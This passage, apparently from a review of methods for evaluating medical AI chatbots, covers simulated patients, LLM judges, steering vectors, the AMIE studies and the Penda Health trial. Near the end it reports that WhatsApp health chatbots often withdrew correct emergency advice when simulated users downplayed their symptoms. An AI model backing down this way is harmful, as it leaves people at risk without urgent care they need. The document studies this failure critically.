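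Playing a confused patient also goes against a model's training, because a good assistant keeps track of what it has said. Hoang and colleagues suggest that larger models may do worse because their answers are more coherent and self-aware. In their ranking, the small Llama 3.1 8B came first, and gpt-oss-20b beat the larger gpt-oss-120b with both methods of building the patient. The method generally mattered more than which model played the patient.

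### When one model certifies another

Because clinicians' time is expensive, developers often use an LLM judge to rate how realistic a virtual patient is. This can be circular. The judge usually sees the persona and checks the conversation against it, so a high score means the virtual patient matched its persona, even if the persona doesn't resemble any real patient. The two models may also have learned the same inaccurate patterns of how patients talk. If both associate depression with long, well-organised descriptions of feelings, the virtual patient will produce them and the judge will rate them as realistic.

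Hoang and colleagues report that in an earlier study of simulated therapy patients, the LLM judge's fidelity scores and the experts' ratings showed opposite trends. A developer who used such a judge to choose between designs would have picked the one the experts rated lower.

The health section of *PersonaChatBench* (2026) pairs 200 medical cases with five personas and a neutral version, giving 1,200 conversations for each chatbot it tests. Each case passed a series of automated checks, but these didn't compare the simulated patients with human ones, and the researchers acknowledge that the checks are not equivalent to clinicians validating the consultations. *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* has a judge that agrees very closely with physicians (a kappa of 0.92 on diagnoses), but it grades the doctor model's diagnosis, so its accuracy isn't evidence that the patient is realistic.

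Hoang and colleagues reduce the problem by giving the model a narrower job. It labels each message, for example as positive, negative or neutral, and they compare the totals with those from human conversations. The labels matched the majority view of mental health professionals on 85% of messages for emotion and 80% for stage of therapy. The professionals also compared pairs of simulated conversations, and their preferences matched the benchmark's ranking 92% of the time. That figure covers only pairs of simulators at least four places apart in a ranking of 14, so it does not show that the benchmark can distinguish simulators that rank close together. The people in the human conversations were also mostly not patients in treatment, so even a score of 100 would not show that a simulator behaves like someone who is.

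### Steering and training

Some researchers have given up on describing the patient in a prompt and instead change how the model computes its reply. *Beyond Prompt* does this for patients with cognitive impairment:

1. A language model writes pairs of replies to the same question, one from an impaired patient and one from a healthy person. Asked about yesterday, for instance, the impaired patient can't decide whether they were reading at home or at school.
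2. The researchers run the pairs through the model that will play the patient and record its hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text.
3. They subtract the healthy states from the impaired ones and average the differences. The result is a *steering vector*, which represents the impairment as a direction in those numbers.
4. While the model writes, they add the vector to its hidden state at some of the tokens (words or parts of words).

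At each token, the calculation is:

new state = old state + z × α × vector

Here α is a fixed strength, and z is 1 with probability *s* and 0 otherwise. If *s* is 0.3, the vector affects about three tokens in ten. Earlier methods made an impairment more severe by raising α, which tends to make the text incoherent. Changing *s* instead varies the impairment more steadily, from occasional lapses to constant ones.

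Steering the model this way gave the researchers 18.5% better control over severity than the best alternative. Human raters gave the steered patients 3.96 for authenticity, compared with 3.83 for the best prompted ones. The gain is small, but the steered model was Qwen3-8B and the prompted one was GPT-5, which is far larger.

The method is circular in its own way. Recordings of impaired patients are scarce, so the vector comes from how a language model portrays impairment, and another model helped set its strength. The severity setting also doesn't correspond to any clinical scale, so a teacher can ask for a more forgetful patient but not for one with a particular score on a memory test.

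Developers can fine-tune a model, or train it further, on human conversations. Hoang and colleagues report that training on the same crowd-sourced and acted conversations they use as their reference made simulated patients with depression more realistic. Such training would also teach a model any habits that actors have and patients don't. Developers who can get consent to use real conversations, such as the 2,053 that Matos and colleagues analysed, could train on some and keep the rest to test whether the simulator behaves like patients whose conversations it wasn't trained on.

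## What studies with real patients add

Google has tested a medical chatbot, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), with virtual patients, then with actors, and finally with real patients at a clinic in Boston. AMIE takes a patient's history by text chat and suggests possible diagnoses. The three stages give some idea of which findings from simulation hold up in the clinic.

### AMIE with virtual patients and actors

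The researchers first used simulated patients to produce training data. For a version of AMIE that manages an illness over several visits, described in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026), they generated conversations between simulated doctors and patients, graded and filtered them automatically, and trained AMIE on those that passed. They also used language models alone to recreate their whole study with actors. This let them compare versions of AMIE without recruiting anyone.

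The researchers used an LLM judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to help decide how AMIE should draft treatment plans. The judge compared AMIE's plans with reference plans for 20 practice cases and chose AMIE's 75% to 95% of the time, depending on the design and the criterion. The researchers attributed part of this to the known tendency of LLM judges to favour generated text, and used the scores only to choose between designs. That is reasonable unless some designs gain more from the bias than others, for example by producing longer plans.

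The researchers compared AMIE with doctors by hiring actors to play patients. In the first of these studies, which Tu and colleagues published in 2025, AMIE and 20 primary care doctors held text consultations on 159 scenarios. The actors didn't know whether they were talking to AMIE or a doctor. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, specialist physicians rated it higher on 30 of 32 criteria, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. Later studies covered 100 scenarios with repeat visits, and consultations that included material such as images.

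The main criticism of these studies is that doctors don't normally work by text chat. They can usually see, hear and examine the patient, and they don't have to type their explanations. The studies therefore show that AMIE did better than doctors by text chat, the medium it works in, but it may not do better in an ordinary appointment.

### One hundred patients in Boston

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on patients who had booked an urgent appointment at a large primary care practice. Between April and November 2025, 100 of them completed a chat with AMIE up to five days before seeing a doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. AMIE also wrote a treatment plan, which the researchers kept from both patient and doctor.

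A physician watched every chat live through screen sharing and had to stop it if someone was at risk of harm, if the chat distressed the patient, if AMIE might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked. None of the 100 chats had to be stopped, but the physicians made remarks to three patients: one to rule out an emergency, one to clarify when to seek emergency care, and one to correct AMIE, which had said that a past operation was still to come. The absence of stops is reassuring, but 100 chats are too few to rule out serious problems in about 2% of such chats.

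The participants were also a selected group. Clinic staff had already judged that none of them needed emergency care. The study excluded children, pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints, people whose main language was not English, and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer. People over 60 made over half of the clinic's urgent visits in that period, but only 39% of participants said they were 50 or older.

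Two patients got past the screening because the reason recorded for their visit was not what they wanted to discuss. One had a concern related to pregnancy and the other a mental health concern, so the researchers excluded them. An actor playing a patient would raise a different problem from the one on the booking only if the script required it.

Two of the 100 patients missed their appointments, which left 98 for analysis. Eight weeks after each visit, three physicians who hadn't seen AMIE's output read the patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. Their diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 88 cases (90%), among its top three suggestions in 73 (75%) and first in 55 (56%).

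In 52 of the cases, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so it rested on clinical judgement. Many of the doctors had read AMIE's list before the visit, and if it influenced their diagnosis, that would have raised AMIE's score. This probably isn't the main reason the score was high, because AMIE's accuracy was only somewhat lower in the 46 cases that a test had confirmed.

Panels of three physicians also rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans against the doctors', without being told which was which. Their ratings did not differ significantly for the quality of the diagnoses or for how safe and appropriate the plans were. The panels judged the doctors' plans more practical (top rating in 91 cases, compared with 73 for AMIE's) and more cost-effective (86, compared with 66).

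The doctors had more information than AMIE because they could examine the patient and read the medical record and AMIE's transcript. AMIE therefore had reason to consider more diagnoses and suggest more tests. The blinding was also imperfect. Brodeur and colleagues report that the raters guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct.

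### Which results carried over

The table compares the findings from the studies with actors to what happened in Boston.

| With actors | With patients in Boston |
|---|---|
| Clinicians rated AMIE's conversations highly | They did so again, with higher ratings than before |
| Actors rated AMIE's conversations highly | Patients' ratings were mostly favourable but lower than the actors' |
| Actors found AMIE trustworthy | Fewer than half of patients thought it honest or expected it to keep their information confidential |
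| AMIE's diagnoses and plans were better than the doctors' | Overall quality was similar, and the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective |
| AMIE managed illnesses over several visits | Not tested, because each patient had one chat |
| AMIE interpreted images and other material | Not tested, because the chat was text only |

The study also couldn't test whether AMIE recognises a real emergency, since none of the patients had to be sent to emergency care.

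The clinicians' higher ratings are hard to interpret because AMIE had changed. In Boston it ran on Gemini 2.5, a newer model than earlier versions used, with new instructions and no additional medical training. The researchers had adjusted those instructions using more simulated patients and feedback from clinicians. A better model could have hidden any loss of quality caused by moving from actors to real patients.

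The patients' lower ratings are more informative, because a better model should have raised them. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that they may reflect a basic limitation of testing patient-facing AI on actors. This is most plausible for trust, since an actor shares no private medical information that a chatbot could leak. Patients also gave AMIE lower marks for involving them in treatment decisions, but a simpler explanation for those is that the researchers had told it to leave such decisions to the doctor.

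Physicians also rated AMIE higher than patients did on all four questions that both groups answered, which covered empathy, the patient's welfare, and how well AMIE understood and addressed concerns. An LLM judge validated against physicians' ratings could therefore overestimate how satisfied patients are.

AMIE lost its lead over the doctors when real patients replaced the actors, but the doctors had also gone back to working in their usual way. The result therefore doesn't prove that the tests with actors had overstated AMIE's ability. Researchers could separate the two effects by having doctors see the actors in person or treat real patients by text.

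Brodeur and colleagues compared ratings but not transcripts from the two settings, so they can't say whether patients volunteered more than actors or told their stories differently. Interviews with the supervisors give a few hints. Older patients often needed a long time because they typed slowly, took many medicines or had complex histories, and AMIE had to steer some patients back to the relevant details. Patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have made them less likely to challenge AMIE with something they had read online.

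Brodeur and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score AMIE's working list of diagnoses after each turn. In conversations where AMIE's first choice turned out to be right, the list was fairly accurate early on and improved with more questions. In the others, the list was about as accurate at the end as at the start, although AMIE's confidence rose in both groups. This suggests a kind of failure that tests with virtual patients could overlook. A virtual patient that withholds facts tests whether a chatbot asks enough questions, but the real patients in these conversations answered AMIE's questions and its list still didn't become much more accurate.

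### Why the Boston study can't validate the simulations

The study had a single arm, so every patient talked to AMIE. Two of the researchers acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) that without a comparison group they can't say how much AMIE improved on the clinic's usual practice.

To test whether simulation predicts performance, researchers need simulated and real results for several versions of a chatbot, or for many separate cases, as with the customer-service agents. A comparison group alone would not be enough, because one version could do well in both settings by coincidence.

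The Boston researchers came close to comparing two versions of AMIE. After 50 chats, it had become slow, so they replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster and less capable Gemini 2.5 Flash. But they didn't assign patients to the two models at random, and with about 50 patients on each, they could have detected only a large difference in accuracy.

A clinical study that screens out emergencies also cannot test how a chatbot handles them. Suppose two chatbots handle routine complaints equally well, but one recognises every heart attack and the other recognises none. Simulated patients with chest pain would reveal the difference. The clinical study would find no difference, and so would seem to contradict an accurate simulation. It would also fail to expose a simulation that wrongly rated both chatbots as safe in an emergency.

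Better designs are feasible. Google's SymptomAI study randomly assigned people to five chatbots. Running simulated users through the same five would show whether the simulation ranks them in the same order as the results from real people. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a randomised trial by Tao and colleagues in which having a chatbot take patients' histories made their later specialist appointments more efficient.

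Researchers could use the Boston data for a cheaper test. They could build a virtual patient from each of the 98 cases, have it talk to the same version of AMIE, and check whether AMIE misses the diagnosis in the same cases as it did with the real patients. The Oxford trial made this kind of comparison, but with only ten scenarios.

### Better notes but no clear gain for patients in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during the visit and show a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red signal before continuing. The tool does not interact with patients.

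*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda tested the tool before its launch. The quality team reviewed 100 cases from an earlier version and found no unsafe advice. Staff then used the new version and tried to make it fail. They found, for instance, that acknowledging one red alert could set off another before the officer had finished typing.

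These tests missed two problems that appeared in the clinics. When many officers used the tool at once, it slowed so much that its advice could arrive too late. Officers also often ignored red alerts. Penda discovered this by running the tool silently for officers who had no access to it, recording the alerts without showing them. In the first month, officers who could see the alerts left only slightly fewer serious problems unresolved than those who couldn't. Penda responded by coaching officers and showing them how they compared with their colleagues. A silent run tests the tool on real patients at no risk to them and gives developers a baseline that no simulated case can provide.

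Korom and colleagues then compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Physicians who read a random sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when officers had AI Consult. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, estimated reductions of 19% and 22%. It agreed with the physicians that both kinds of error fell, but its estimate for treatment was well above theirs. One possible reason is that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o come from the same company and may favour similar treatment plans. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

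A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured what happened to patients. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients.

| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failed within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
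| Experts found the diagnosis appropriate | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Experts found the treatment plan appropriate | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

An odds ratio below 1 means the outcome was less likely with the tool. The odds ratio in the first row is below 1 even though the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, because the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, and the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. The interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher, so the trial can't show whether the tool helped patients recover.

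Notes could improve without a clear effect on patients for several reasons. About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without the tool, so even a large benefit would have changed few outcomes. The experts graded the officers' notes, and a fuller note can describe the same care. The trial also found no significant difference in how often officers used antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice linked to red alerts and found that officers had fully followed only 19.5% of them and ignored 23.2%.

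Some patients may have benefited a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her find an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. Such cases may be too rare to affect the average.

The simulated evidence for tools like this comes mostly from written cases, in which language models match or outperform clinicians on some tasks. The experts in the trial judged about 92% of the advice they reviewed to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, which is consistent with that evidence. But written cases don't include officers who can ignore the advice or patients who would have recovered anyway, so these tests could not have predicted how much the tool would help.

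### Simulated users on WhatsApp

*SIM-UT* tested three WhatsApp health chatbots: one that screens people for a breathing programme in India, one about hearing problems in South Africa, and a diabetes coach in Kenya. The chatbots often withdrew correct emergency advice when a simulated user played down the symptoms.

The simulated users wrote to the chatbots' WhatsApp numbers, so the test also covered the software around the language model. In Kenya, some failures came from that software. In one case, the chatbot warned a woman about her blood pressure after she had given birth, and the software closed the session as soon as she sent a polite reply. In another, the software returned the user to the main menu after referring her to a clinician, so her next message, about voices telling her to harm her baby, reached neither the chatbot nor a person.

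The simulation setup also caused an error. All the Kenyan scenarios initially ran from a single WhatsApp contact, and the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, so it addressed a farmer as the new mother from the previous scenario. With real users, this would probably happen only if people shared a phone.

After several rounds of changes, the chatbots did better in most of the simulated tests. In India, the number of unsuitable people accepted into the programme fell from 4 of 18 to 0 of 14. The South African chatbot improved less in a case of suspected meningitis. It stopped agreeing that a child could wait until morning, but never advised anything more urgent than visiting a clinic or pharmacy soon.

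It is unknown whether these results match what happens in practice. Local staff compared the simulated users with samples of earlier conversations and found them representative, but the researchers don't report outcomes for real users or how often the chatbots backed down in real conversations. The lead researchers work for UserTrace, the company that developed the method, so an independent check would be especially useful. The organisations that run the chatbots could search their logs for users who played down a symptom after an emergency warning, then compare how often the chatbot withdrew its advice before and after the changes.
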